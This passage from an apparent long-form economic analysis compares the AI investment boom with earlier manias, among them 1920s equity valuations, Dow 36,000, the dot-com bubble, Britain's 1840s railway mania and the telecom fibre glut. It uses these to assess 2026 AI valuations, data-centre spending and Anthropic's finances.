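David also disputed the claim that computers were spreading much faster than electricity had. He said that computers' share of the services from business equipment grew by about 26% a year from 1979 to 1997, almost exactly as fast as the share of factory power from motors on the shop floor grew between 1899 and 1914. The match is partly luck, since only one series adjusts for quality. The same reply doesn't work for AI, because its use is plainly growing much faster than that of computers or electricity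 did.

Companies can use a technology without reorganising around it. By 1919 electric motors already supplied more than half of the power for factory machinery, but the surge in productivity had barely begun. A company that gives its staff a chatbot to write the same reports for the same meetings is like a factory that used an electric motor to turn its old drive shaft. In the 1980s many companies used personal computers largely as terminals for the mainframes they already owned, and David thought the computers had done little to change how work was organised.

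Rapid improvement in a technology can slow reorganisation. David pointed out that constant innovation keeps people from settling into efficient routines. A firm that redesigns its work around this spring's AI model may have to do it again in the autumn, so a sensible manager might prefer to wait.

The optimists' best answer is that AI can do some of the reorganising itself. An AI model can rewrite old software, document a procedure and suggest how to shorten it, whereas an electric motor couldn't help plan a better factory. This would remove some of the most expensive work in the J-curve and could cut the delay considerably. AI would do less about contracts, regulations and managers who don't want to lose their departments. A firm with many such obstacles may benefit soonest by setting up new operations, as manufacturers did in the 1920s when they built new plants instead of converting old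 ones.

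## The claim that old measures of share value no longer apply

Share prices can rise long before a technology raises productivity, because investors pay today for profits they expect many years from now. Investors usually judge whether shares are expensive by the price-earnings ratio, which is the price of a share divided by the company's yearly profit per share. In a boom this ratio often rises far above its old average. Sceptics then say shares cost too much, and optimists reply that the average comes from a time of slower growth. Faster growth does justify higher prices, but the difficulty is that a little extra growth is enough to justify a very high price.

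### From growth to price

Suppose a share will pay a dividend of D next year, dividends will grow at a rate g for ever, and investors want a return of r. The share price then also grows at g. Someone who pays P today will have the dividend and a share worth P(1 + g) a year from now, and together these must equal P(1 + r):

P(1 + r) = D + P(1 + g), so P = D / (r − g)

Economists call this the Gordon growth model, after Myron Gordon (not the Robert Gordon who doubted the "new economy"). It dates from the 1950s and adapts a 1938 model by John Burr Williams, according to Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025). With a dividend of 1 and a required return of 7%, it gives these prices:

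| Growth of dividends | Price |
|---|---|
| 3% | 25 |
| 4% | 33 |
| 5% | 50 |
| 6% | 100 |
| 7% | no finite price |

One extra percentage point of growth doubles the price from 50 to 100. Economists need about six years of data to detect a one-point rise in productivity growth that has already happened, so nobody can predict growth over the next fifty years to within a point. An optimist can therefore defend almost any price with a growth assumption that isn't obviously absurd.

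The formula does provide one check on optimism, because it assumes that growth lasts for ever. If a company's dividends grew by 6% a year in an economy growing by 4%, they would be nearly seven times as large relative to the economy after a century. Most fast growth ends much sooner. If dividends grow by 6% for ten years and by 4% after that, the share is worth about 39, only 18% more than with 4% growth throughout. An investor who mistakes this level effect for a permanent rise in growth may pay 100 for the share.

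### Fisher's plateau

In October 1929, Irving Fisher of Yale, one of the most famous economists in America, said that share prices had reached "what looks like a permanently high plateau". He had made $10 million in the boom. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, had risen about sixfold in eight years to a peak of 381 on 3 September (Latson, *The Worst Stock Tip in History*, 2014).

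Fisher set out his reasons after the crash in *The stock market crash - and after* (Fisher, 1930). He thought companies would earn more because they were applying science to industry in an organised way. He cited the spread of electric motors through the country's factories as evidence of technical progress. He also credited better management, more cooperative workers, mergers and seven years of stable money.

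Another "basic reason for the new plateau" was the ban on alcohol, which the country repealed in 1933. Fisher had suggested that prohibition was worth over $6 billion a year, or about 6% of national output. He cited Herbert Hoover's opinion that it had made workers at least 10% more efficient. When Fisher tried to arrange a debate at an economists' meeting in 1927, he could not find one American economist willing to oppose prohibition on economic grounds.

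Most of these reasons describe one-time gains. If sober workers produce 10% more, output rises by 10% once, and workers and customers will probably get much of the gain. Stable money could instead make shares less risky and so lower the return that investors require, but only for as long as money stayed stable.

The shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange lost 30% of their value that autumn, and the Dow had lost nearly half by mid-November. In July 1932 it stood at 41, 89% below its peak of 381, which it did not pass again until November 1954. According to Dimand's *Irving Fisher and Financial Economics* (2007), Fisher lost $11 million. The forecaster Roger Babson became famous for predicting the crash, though he had also predicted crashes in 1926, 1927 and 1928.

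Some economists still defend Fisher. In *The Stock Market Crash of 1929*, McGrattan and Prescott (2001) estimate that shares cost 14 to 19 times earnings at the peak, which is not extreme. They also tried to avoid guessing future dividends by adding up the value of what companies owned. Buildings, machines and inventories were worth 1.14 times national output to shareholders after tax. McGrattan and Prescott inferred the value of research and other intangible assets from the profits that the physical assets could not explain. Using an inflation-adjusted interest rate of 5%, they estimate that companies were worth 2.75 times national output, and investors paid at most 1.67 times.

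This method has the same weakness as the growth formula, because it also divides by the interest rate minus growth. At an interest rate of 6%, their equations give a value of about 1.6 times output, which implies that shares were slightly too expensive. At 4%, which they consider normal for the years after the Second World War, the equations give about ten times output, an implausible figure. They also use the growth rate from 1925 to 1929, which assumes that the boom would continue.

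Fisher's view that shares were reasonably priced was defensible given what people knew in 1929, but his prediction that prices would stay at that level was not, because it depended on profits and confidence holding up whatever happened next.

### Whether investors chose the right inventions

Even investors who overpay may be good at telling important inventions from trivial ones. Nicholas (2008), in *Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups?*, studied how investors valued companies' patents between 1910 and 1939. Patents added much more to share prices in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and investors responded to the quality of the inventions. Nicholas concludes that innovation was an important cause of the boom in the late 1920s. The crash did not greatly change the value of companies' knowledge relative to their physical assets, so investors did not sell mainly because they had discovered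 that the inventions were worthless.

Evidence from a longer period supports this. *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, by Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, examines how share prices reacted to news of patents granted from 1926 to 2010. The patents investors valued most also tended to receive more citations later.

Investors can rank inventions correctly and still pay too much for all of them. Haddad, Ho and Loualiche (2022), in *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation*, used over a million patents and found that during bubbles an innovation raises its creator's share price by 40% more than later results justify. Competitors' share prices hardly move, even though the innovation hurts their profits. They argue that this happens because investors disagree about which firms will succeed. If the buyers of each company's shares expect that company to beat the others, the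 industry as a whole is overpriced, because the companies can't all win.

### Dow 36,000

The journalist James Glassman and the economist Kevin Hassett, who now compares the AI boom with the 1990s, published *Dow 36,000* in September 1999. The Dow had averaged about 9,000 early that year. Shares in general already cost more than twice their historical average of about 14 times earnings, according to *Dow Infinity*, a sympathetic review in the Washington Examiner.

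Glassman and Hassett's theory relied on a lower required return, not faster growth, and had little to do with technology. Mankiw (1999), in *The Dow Will Hit 36,000! (Someday)*, sets out the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Shares have historically returned about six percentage points a year more than bonds.
2. Investors demanded this extra return, called the equity risk premium, because they thought shares were riskier.
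3. Over twenty years or so, shares are no riskier than bonds.
4. As investors learn this, they will stop demanding the premium.
5. Without the premium, the right level for the Dow is 36,000.

The growth formula shows how the last step can work. Suppose that with the Dow at 9,000, companies pay dividends of 180 and increase them by 5% a year. Investors then earn 7%. If they become willing to accept 5.5%, the yield on government bonds, the price rises to 180 / (0.055 − 0.05), or 36,000. If they still want one extra percentage point for risk, the price is only 12,000. And if they accept 5.5% but dividends also grow by 5.5% a year, the formula gives no finite price. Crossing Wall Street's *The Dow Hits a New All-Time* makes this last objection, joking that the book was not bullish enough.

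The third premise is the faulty one. Glassman (2021) explains in *Finally, on the Brink of Dow 36,000* that it came from the economist Jeremy Siegel, who had found that American shares never lost money after inflation over periods of 17 years or more. But Siegel's records begin in 1802, so they contain only about eleven separate 17-year periods. Many investors also need their money sooner.

More importantly, shares were safe over long periods partly because they paid the premium. Suppose they beat inflation by an average of 7% a year, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each year is independent of the last. The chance of a loss after inflation over 17 years is then about 7%. If investors who believe shares are safe bid prices up until the average return is 5.5 points lower, that chance rises to about 38%.

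Mankiw was kinder than most critics. Standard economic models implied that the equity premium should be less than one percentage point, and nobody knew why it had been so large. He thought it might have fallen permanently, but not to zero, since a bad shock could easily make investors nervous again.

Glassman and Hassett wrote that shares "should be priced two to four times higher – today", and guessed that prices would take three to five years to reach that level (Livewire Markets, *Does Dow 40,000 Vindicate Dow 36,000?*). Five years later the Dow was still at about 10,000. It reached 36,000 around 1 November 2021, 22 years after *Dow 36,000* came out (Regan 2021, *Remember 'Dow 36,000'?*).

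This does not prove the book right. Rising from 9,000 to 36,000 in five years would have required gains of 32% a year, while the actual gain was about 6% a year. At that rate, share prices quadruple in 24 years without any change in how investors think about risk.

### Can a bubble be rational?

The dot-com boom was much more extreme than the rise in the Dow. The Nasdaq index, which included most internet companies, rose nearly fivefold between the end of 1995 and March 2000. It then fell by 78% in two and a half years and did not return to its peak until 2015.

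The financial economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi have offered two explanations for high share prices in technology booms, besides the conclusion many people reached that investors were irrational. The simpler one is that uncertainty about growth raises the price of a share. Advisor Perspectives gives an example with a dividend of $1 and a required return of 10%. If growth is certain to be 5%, the share is worth $20. If growth is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the share is worth either about $11 or $100, for an average of about $56, although expected growth is still 5%.

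Such a price can also fall sharply when growth expectations change. If the chance of 9% growth drops from 50% to 40%, the price falls to $47. If investors learn that growth will be only 1%, it falls to $11, 80% below the original price, even though nobody made a mistake in setting that price.

The example exaggerates the effect because it allows dividends to grow by 9% forever. If growth is uncertain for only twenty years and is 5% after that, the share is worth about $23 instead of $20. Pástor and Veronesi applied a more careful version to Nasdaq companies, and Advisor Perspectives reports that it produced prices and price swings fairly similar to the real ones. This shows that sensible investors could have paid those prices, but not that the actual investors were sensible.

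Pástor and Veronesi's other explanation, in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), is about risk. They imagine a new technology that a few small firms are trying out. If it fails, investors with money in many industries lose little, so they don't demand much extra return. Good news raises expected profits and the firms' share prices, but it also makes it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. Investors can then no longer avoid its risks by owning other shares, so they demand a higher return. Late in the process, that can push prices down even while profits are improving.

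Hindsight makes the pattern look predictable. Historians study the technologies that succeeded, but investors at the time did not know which ones would. In the model, investors never expect prices to fall, and on average they earn a fair return.

Pástor and Veronesi found supporting evidence in two booms. Between 1997 and 2002, Nasdaq shares became about twice as sensitive to movements in the whole market, as the theory predicts. American railway shares also became more sensitive in the 1850s and fell further than other shares up to 1857, around the time it became clear that the country would adopt railways on a large scale.

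Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model with Pástor and Veronesi's own code and found that, with the original settings, prices rise and fall only if the decision whether to adopt the technology across the economy falls on a single date fixed in advance. Just before that date, a little good news can change the expected decision from never adopting to adopting now, and the return investors require jumps. If firms can adopt whenever they like, as real firms can, the expected adoption date gradually moves closer and share prices keep rising.

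Gutierrez and Ready also tested the theory against the dot-com crash. If greater risk from widespread adoption had caused the crash, prices should have fallen while expected profits were still rising, but profits collapsed along with prices. AI shares and profits rose together from late 2022 to the end of 2025. Gutierrez and Ready conclude that if an AI bubble bursts, greater risk from widespread adoption is unlikely to be the reason. Their criticism does not refute the simpler explanation based on uncertain growth, which fits a crash in which investors learned that profits would be disappointing.

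### Share prices in late 2026

The claim that old measures no longer apply has a milder form in 2026. In November the financial website 24/7 Wall St. wrote that anyone calling the market expensive was "working off stale math" (24/7 Wall St., *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7*, 2026). Profit forecasts for the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, had risen 34% during the year, while prices had risen only 7%.

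Shares look cheap or very expensive depending on which profits one uses:

| Price of the S&P 500 divided by | Ratio | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast profits for the next 12 months (5 November) | 17.7 | 19.1, ten-year average |
| Profits for 2026 (4 December) | 19.9 | – |
| Average profits of the past ten years, after inflation (September) | 40.3 | 44.2 in late 1999; 25.2 in June 1901 |

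The middle figure is the index's level of 7,297 (Yardeni, 2026, *Economic Week Ahead*) divided by profits of $367 per share (MarketWatch, 2026, *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year*). The last row is Shiller's measure, as reported by Leger (2026) in *Shiller CAPE Ratio*. Leger uses it to estimate that the S&P 500 will return 1.3% a year over the next 16 years, but says the measure is a poor guide to returns over the next one to five years.

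A ratio of 40 on one measure and 20 on another means that profits are about twice their ten-year average. Whether shares are expensive therefore depends mainly on whether profits will stay that high. Suppose companies pay out 60% of their profits in dividends and share buybacks, and investors want a return of 7% a year. Analysts expect profits of about $428 per share in 2027. If profits keep growing from that level, they need to grow by about 3.5% a year for ever to justify the index's price, which is modest. If they first fall back to their ten-year average, they need to grow by 5.5% a year, which is probably faster than the whole economy can grow, even counting inflation.

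Analysts overestimate the coming year's profits by 5.9% on average, according to MarketWatch, but an error of that size would hardly matter here. A larger danger is that the AI boom itself is raising profits temporarily. If a chipmaker sells $100 billion of chips at a $60 billion profit, it records that profit immediately, while a buyer who expects the chips to last five years records a cost of only $20 billion a year. Their combined profits before tax are $40 billion higher in the first year, but if the orders stop, the chipmaker loses the $60 billion profit while the buyer still records the yearly cost. Broadcom, which designs AI chips, expected its sales in its latest quarter to be 93% higher than a year earlier.

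Anthropic's share price depends much more on distant growth. The maker of the Claude models sold shares to the public on 19 November at $83 each. They closed that day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion (The Straits Times, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). It was briefly worth more than $2 trillion (Bonifacic, *Anthropic is now a public company worth more than $1 trillion*, 2026). Its main rival, OpenAI, has no public share price.

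Reports before the sale differed even on the size of the valuation. *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (The Straits Times, 2026) gave a maximum of $1.02 trillion, while *Anthropic's IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026) gave $1.4 trillion for the same terms. At the top price of $78 a share, these figures imply about 13 billion and 18 billion shares. The larger count presumably includes shares that employees and lenders have a right to receive later.

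Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, or $68 billion at a yearly rate, so investors were paying about 26 times sales. If they want a return of 10% a year for ten years, receive no dividends, and can then sell at 20 times earnings, Anthropic would have to be worth $4.5 trillion in 2036 and earn about $227 billion a year. If it keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, it would need revenue of about $900 billion, more than either Amazon or Walmart had in 2025. Revenue would have to grow 30% a year for ten years, or 42% a year if competition cuts the profit margin to 10%.

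Revenue can stall quickly, so growth of 30% may be hard even for a company whose revenue rose twelvefold in the past year. Yardeni cites a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target. Singh's *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* puts Anthropic's infrastructure commitments at nearly $901 billion, or about 13 years of revenue at the current rate. Anthropic may have to sell more shares to pay for them, which would leave existing shareholders with a smaller stake in the company.

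A one-in-three chance of $2.7 trillion in revenue, and otherwise none, would justify the same price as revenue of $900 billion, so an investor does not have to think $900 billion is likely. This is Pástor and Veronesi's point about uncertainty. Buying on those odds could be rational, but the investor would lose everything two times out of three.

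## The claim that demand will fill whatever is built

High share prices make it easy for companies to raise money, and in a technology boom they spend much of it on construction. Railways, cables and data centres take years to finish, so somebody has to decide how much to build before most of the customers exist. Optimists often argue that builders can hardly overdo it:

1. New capacity makes a service cheaper.
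2. People use more of a service when it gets cheaper, and they find uses for it that nobody planned.
3. Construction is slow, so a company that waits for the demand will be too late.
4. So companies should build as much as they can, as soon as they can.

The first three steps are often true. But builders also need the demand to arrive before their money runs out, and at a price that covers their costs. If the price falls by two thirds, customers have to buy three times as much for revenue to stay the same.

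### Britain's railways in the 1840s

British railway companies were private, but they needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell. Parliament approved 91 miles of new line in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. In 1845 the country had only about 2,400 miles in service.

The figures below come from *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), a study of the boom by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko. The shares of GDP are derived from his data.

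| Year | Miles in service | Investment | Investment as share of GDP | Revenue | Revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 2,044 | £4.8m | 1.0% | £4.5m | £2,202 |
| 1845 | 2,441 | £13.1m | 2.4% | £6.1m | £2,499 |
| 1847 | 3,945 | £43.9m | 7.3% | £8.4m | £2,129 |
| 1849 | 6,032 | £24.8m | 4.2% | £11.4m | £1,890 |
| 1852 | 7,336 | £9.7m | 1.7% | £15.0m | £2,045 |

At the peak in 1847, investors spent more than twice as much on railways as the government spent on the military. *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (Campbell and Turner, 2015) gives a slightly lower peak of 6.7% of GDP.

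Odlyzko calculates that investors were implicitly expecting railway revenue of about £60 million a year by 1850 or 1852. The figure roughly follows from enthusiasts' forecasts of a network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles, since 25,000 miles at the 1845 revenue of £2,500 a mile comes to just over £60 million. £60 million was ten times what railways earned in 1845, more than a tenth of GDP, and about as much as the whole country paid in national taxes. Railways earned £15 million in 1852.

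### Why investors believed it

Some good evidence supported the belief. Between 1842 and 1846, according to Campbell and Turner, the ten largest railways cut their average fares, yet their receipts rose by 42% while their mileage grew by only 25%.

Investors in the 1840s also remembered the railway boom of the mid-1830s, which had drawn about half as much investment. Share prices collapsed after that boom, but the lines opened and did well. Within a few years the crash looked like a mistake, and anyone who had listened to the sceptics in 1836 had missed out. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, calls the episode a wildly speculative mania that nevertheless made money for its investors.

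Railway promoters in the 1830s forecast revenue by hiring "traffic takers" to count the people and goods already moving along the local roads and canals. These forecasts were remarkably accurate, but the same method failed badly in the 1840s.

A count of existing traffic is useful to the first railway in a busy district, but it doesn't show what happens when a rival builds another line nearby. Campbell and Turner reconstructed the network from old timetables and removed one stretch of line at a time to see whether passengers could still complete their journeys. In 1843, 67% of stretches had no alternative route, but by 1850 only 18% of those same stretches still had none. The new lines also reached districts with far fewer people.

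Railway managers may have understood this and built anyway. Suppose two companies each earn £100,000 a year. If one extends into the other's territory, it earns £120,000 and the other £50,000, and if both extend, they earn £70,000 each. Each company does better by extending, whatever the other does, so both extend and end up earning less than they did before. Campbell and Turner think that something like this happened and that managers were not simply incompetent.

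Hardly anyone on either side of the debate over the boom asked how many passengers the lines would carry once they opened. The boom's many critics, including *The Times* and *The Economist*, mostly asked whether the country could afford to build so much. Supporters replied that Britain had spent over £100 million in a single year fighting Napoleon, when it was poorer.

*Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner) found very few naive investors in the records, and railway insiders did no better than other experienced people. *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell, 2012) found that investors predicted the next changes in dividends well, but not later ones. We would expect this if investors studied the railways already running and projected their profits onto a network several times as large.

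### Who gained

By April 1850, railway shares had fallen 66% from their peak. The novelist Charlotte Brontë had invested in a line whose shares first sold for £50, rose to £120 and stood at £20 at the end of 1849. *The Economist* wrote in 1855 that the railways were an honour to the country but that "commercially, they are great failures". Shareholders' returns stayed low for a long time afterwards.

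The public did much better than the investors. Before the railways, the price of coal could double within a dozen miles of the mine, even where the roads were good. By 1852 Britain had three times as much railway as in 1845, built almost entirely at private expense.

The demand did eventually come. British railways reached about 24,000 miles in the early 1920s, within the range that enthusiasts had expected by 1851. Their revenue in 1905 was £109 million, or 6.0% of GDP. But an investor who could have earned 5% a year elsewhere would have needed £1,460 in 1905 to make up for not receiving £100 in 1850.

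People often cite the railways to show that bubbles are good for everyone except the investors. For *Are bubbles good, actually?*, Harford (2025) put this view to Odlyzko and the historians William Quinn and John Turner, who were less optimistic. Odlyzko does accept that it is easy to argue that the boom benefited the British economy as a whole.

Britain would have built railways without a mania, only more slowly and probably with less duplication, so the mania should be compared with that slower construction rather than with having no railways. In 1844 a government Railway Board was trying to plan a national network. Parliament ignored about a third of its recommendations, and the board closed in July 1845, just before the wildest months of the boom.

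### "Doubling every 100 days"

Telecommunications companies in the late 1990s could cite a figure for internet traffic growth to justify building more networks. In April 1998, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* said that internet traffic "has been doubling every 100 days". Six pages later, the department attributed the claim to UUNET, which ran one of the largest long-distance internet networks, but the Associated Press attributed it to the government.

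Odlyzko later traced the claim further back. The department had taken UUNET's estimate from a paper by the software company Inktomi, which credited Mike O'Dell of UUNET. (A 2003 blog post, TaoSecurity's *Words Matter*, instead blames a phone interview with someone at the market research firm J.D. Power. This seems less likely, since the department itself names UUNET.)

The claim had once been true. Coffman and Odlyzko (1998), in *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, found that traffic roughly doubled each year in the early 1990s, grew about a hundredfold over 1995 and 1996 as the public discovered the web, and returned to doubling each year in 1997. Inktomi's data stopped at the end of 1996, so the growth rate the department published was already out of date.

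According to Odlyzko, when UUNET's executives talked about growth, they usually meant the capacity of their own network, while reporters and the public thought they meant traffic on the whole internet. At a 1998 conference, an engineer asked UUNET's John Sidgmore about traffic and Sidgmore answered about capacity, apparently without either of them noticing. By late 2000, O'Dell was writing that traffic doubled only once a year.

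Others kept repeating the faster rate. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* quotes Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, as writing that data traffic was doubling every 90 days in 1999. James Crowe, who ran the network company Level 3, told financial analysts in 2000 that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that the country's fibre therefore could not possibly meet demand within the next few years.

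A year contains 3.65 periods of 100 days, so doubling in each of them means growth of 2^3.65, or about 12.5-fold a year. The gap between this and yearly doubling soon becomes enormous:

| After | Doubling every 100 days | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12.5 times | 2 times |
| 2 years | 158 times | 4 times |
| 3 years | about 2,000 times | 8 times |
| 4 years | about 25,000 times | 16 times |

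Anyone could have checked whether the faster rate, a doubling every three months, was possible. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) starts with the traffic on the main American network at the end of 1994, which is known precisely. If that traffic had doubled every three months until the end of 2000, each of America's 150 million internet users would have been receiving about 5 million bits a second, day and night, when most had modems that could receive at most 28,000.

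Many engineers knew the claim was false. Odlyzko asked members of a network operators' mailing list about it in 2010, and those who had worked at large providers said they had stopped believing it by the late 1990s. Some kept quiet out of loyalty to colleagues. The claim was also useful, because expansion plans get less scrutiny when demand is exploding. At AT&T, Odlyzko told managers that internet traffic was only doubling each year, while AT&T's own was quadrupling. This meant the company was gaining market share, but many managers seemed disappointed.

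### The fibre glut

Builders also wrongly applied the internet's growth rate to the whole long-distance network. At the end of 1997 the internet used only about a tenth of the country's long-distance bandwidth. Telephone calls and private lines, which companies leased for their own data, used the rest and grew much more slowly. The growth rates below come from Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash*.

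| Use | Bandwidth at end of 1997 (total = 100) | Yearly growth | Bandwidth needed four years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls | 45 | 10% | 66 |
| Private lines | 45 | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100 | – | 399 |

Demand therefore grew about fourfold. Over the same four years, companies increased the total miles of fibre fivefold, and better equipment let each fibre carry about 100 times as much data, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold. If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, total demand would have grown about 2,500-fold, and even this new capacity would have been far too small, so the builders' plans were fairly sensible given what they believed.

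They also believed that new capacity would create its own traffic. Coffman and Odlyzko tested this on the link between American networks and JANET, which connects British universities. JANET doubled the link's capacity in May 1998 and announced that use had quickly risen to over 80 million of the available 90 million bits a second on some afternoons. But according to the daily records, total traffic rose by less than a third, and average weekday use fell from nearly 60% of capacity to about 35%. Cheaper and better connections do attract more traffic, but people take time to find uses for them.

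In January 2002, The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* reported that an estimated 95% of fibre was unused. The price of fast connections had fallen by nearly two thirds in three years, but Seattle's businesses still couldn't get them because linking one building to the networks under the streets could cost $200,000. This step was a bottleneck that limited the gain from improving the rest of the network. A hair salon in the city centre had lost business while crews dug up its street 28 times, and it still had no fibre.

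The 95% figure makes the excess capacity sound worse than it was. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* explains that carriers deliberately left a lot of room for growth, which makes sense because digging a trench costs far more than adding fibre to it. But it also reports an estimate that traffic was only 5 to 15% of what the main networks could carry when fully equipped.

Powell (2002), then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, counted more than 60 bankruptcies in the industry. One was that of WorldCom, which owned UUNET and had also committed accounting fraud. Nearly 500,000 people had lost their jobs. TaoSecurity cites Odlyzko's estimate that companies spent $150 billion on unnecessary networks in America and another $50 billion elsewhere.

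If capacity had grown 500-fold and demand fourfold, demand would have had to grow another 125-fold to catch up, which takes about seven years at one doubling a year. This fits the account in Communications of the ACM, according to which companies laid comparatively little new fibre for most of the following decade and much of the old fibre was still unused. Firms that started internet services in those years could buy capacity cheaply, but few of the original investors remained to benefit.

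Builders can also underestimate demand. In the early 1980s the consultants McKinsey told AT&T to expect 800,000 American mobile phone subscribers by 2000, but the actual number was about 100 million. In 2000, mobile phones earned about twice as much as internet connections while carrying less than a tenth of the traffic. Even a correct forecast of how much people will use a network may therefore be a poor guide to what they will pay.

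### AI spending compared with earlier booms

At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $650 billion between them that year, mostly in data centres and the equipment inside them. That is about 2% of American GDP:

| Boom | Investment in one year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1847 | £44 million | 7.3% |
| American telecommunications, 2000 | roughly $120 billion | 1.2% |
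| AI, 2026 | about $650 billion | 2.0% |

The AI figure is approximate. It includes some spending abroad and some on things like warehouses, and it leaves out other builders, such as Oracle. Even a total of $1 trillion would be only about 3% of GDP. Like the railway figure, the AI figure counts everything the companies spend, including the imports that explain why data centres have added so little to American GDP.

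Odlyzko tested the railway plans by asking how much customers would have to pay for them to work. Suppose companies invest $650 billion a year in AI for five years, two thirds of it in chips and other equipment that lasts five years and the rest in buildings and power supplies that last twenty. To earn a 10% return, they would need about $700 billion a year from customers, plus enough to cover electricity and staff. Anthropic and OpenAI together were earning about $120 billion a year in late 2026. Reaching $700 billion in five years would take growth of about 42% a year.

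That is a lot to ask, but railway investors needed customers to spend more than a tenth of one country's GDP. The $700 billion is about 2% of American GDP, and AI companies sell to the whole world. Some of the data centres also make money in other ways, for instance by improving advertising. But AI companies have to pay their researchers too, so only part of their revenue can go to the owners of data centres.

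### Is capacity running ahead of demand?

The research group Epoch AI, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch estimates that the capacity of all the chips sold so far to run AI agents has grown faster, rising 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips are much better at running agents.

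Demand has grown faster than capacity. The two leading laboratories' token sales rose more than sixfold over about the same period. During the fibre boom, by contrast, capacity grew more than a hundred times as much as demand.

Customers are also using the capacity as soon as it is ready. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 and mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Short-term contracts would not be expensive if most of the machines were idle. Still, a shortage can exaggerate demand, as it did in 2000 when Cisco's customers ordered more equipment than they needed.

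Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion that quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. This twelvefold rise happens to be almost exactly the growth rate in the 100-day claim. Two more years at that rate would bring Anthropic's revenue to about $10 trillion a year, or nearly a third of American GDP, so growth has to slow soon. It already fell from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. At 47% a quarter, revenue would grow about 4.7-fold a year, which roughly matches Epoch's estimate of capacity growth. If revenue growth slows further and construction doesn't, the shortage will end.

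Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly over ten years, that is about $90 billion a year, compared with revenue of $68 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. Over five years, it is $179 billion a year. To keep this spending to no more than half its revenue, Anthropic would need revenue to grow 2.6-fold in the ten-year case and 5.3-fold in the five-year case. At 50% growth a year, that would take about two and a half years in the first case and four in the second.

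So Anthropic can afford a sharp slowdown, but not a long pause. Its suppliers are also exposed, because they are building data centres based on its promises.

### Chips wear out sooner

Late demand is a much bigger problem for the owner of a chip than for the owner of a railway. Trains in 1905 could still use track beds built in 1847, and fibre laid in 2000 was still good ten years later. An AI chip may be worth very little after five or six years, even if it still works, because newer chips do the same work with less electricity. If demand for AI came seven years late, as demand for fibre did, most of the chips bought in 2026 would be nearly worthless by then. The buildings and power connections would still be usable, but they are the smaller part of the cost.

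The short life of chips weakens the consolation that a bust at least leaves the public with something useful. It also means a glut of chips should end sooner than the fibre glut did, since companies only have to stop buying for a few years. But that short life matters much less while the shortage lasts, because a data centre that is full from the day it opens can pay for its chips before they become obsolete.

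Better technology could also create a glut without any new construction. Most of the growth in fibre capacity came from equipment that sent more data down each fibre, not from new cables. If better software let each chip serve many more customers, companies could have more capacity than they needed, unless lower prices created enough new demand.

### Suppliers who finance their customers

In the 1990s, equipment makers lent money to young telecommunications companies, which used it to buy the lenders' equipment. Lucent, one of the largest, agreed in 1998 to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, which went bankrupt in 2001. Lucent was partly funding the sales that had looked like evidence of demand.

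AI companies have similar arrangements. In November 2025, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, which runs it on Nvidia's chips. Some of the investors' money will therefore come back to them as sales.

This isn't very worrying in Anthropic's case, because the two investments come to at most $15 billion and Anthropic now takes in more than that from its customers every quarter. Such financing distorts demand much more when the customer has little revenue of its own.

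Nvidia has also promised to pay until 2032 for any capacity that CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, fails to sell. CoreWeave disclosed the order, initially worth $6.3 billion, in September 2025. The guarantee costs Nvidia nothing while chips are scarce, and it helps CoreWeave keep buying them. If demand fell short, Nvidia would have to pay for idle chips just as it was losing orders for new ones.

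## The claim that one cheap input will bring general abundance

If companies build more data centres than customers need, computing will become cheaper. Many AI optimists expect intelligence to become very cheap in any case, and think this would make almost everything else cheap too, because almost everything takes intelligence to make. An earlier generation said much the same about energy. In both cases, the benefit depends on the cheap input's share of the total cost and on what happens to the other costs.

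### Electricity too cheap to meter

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter" in their homes. He also expected famine to disappear and people to live much longer.

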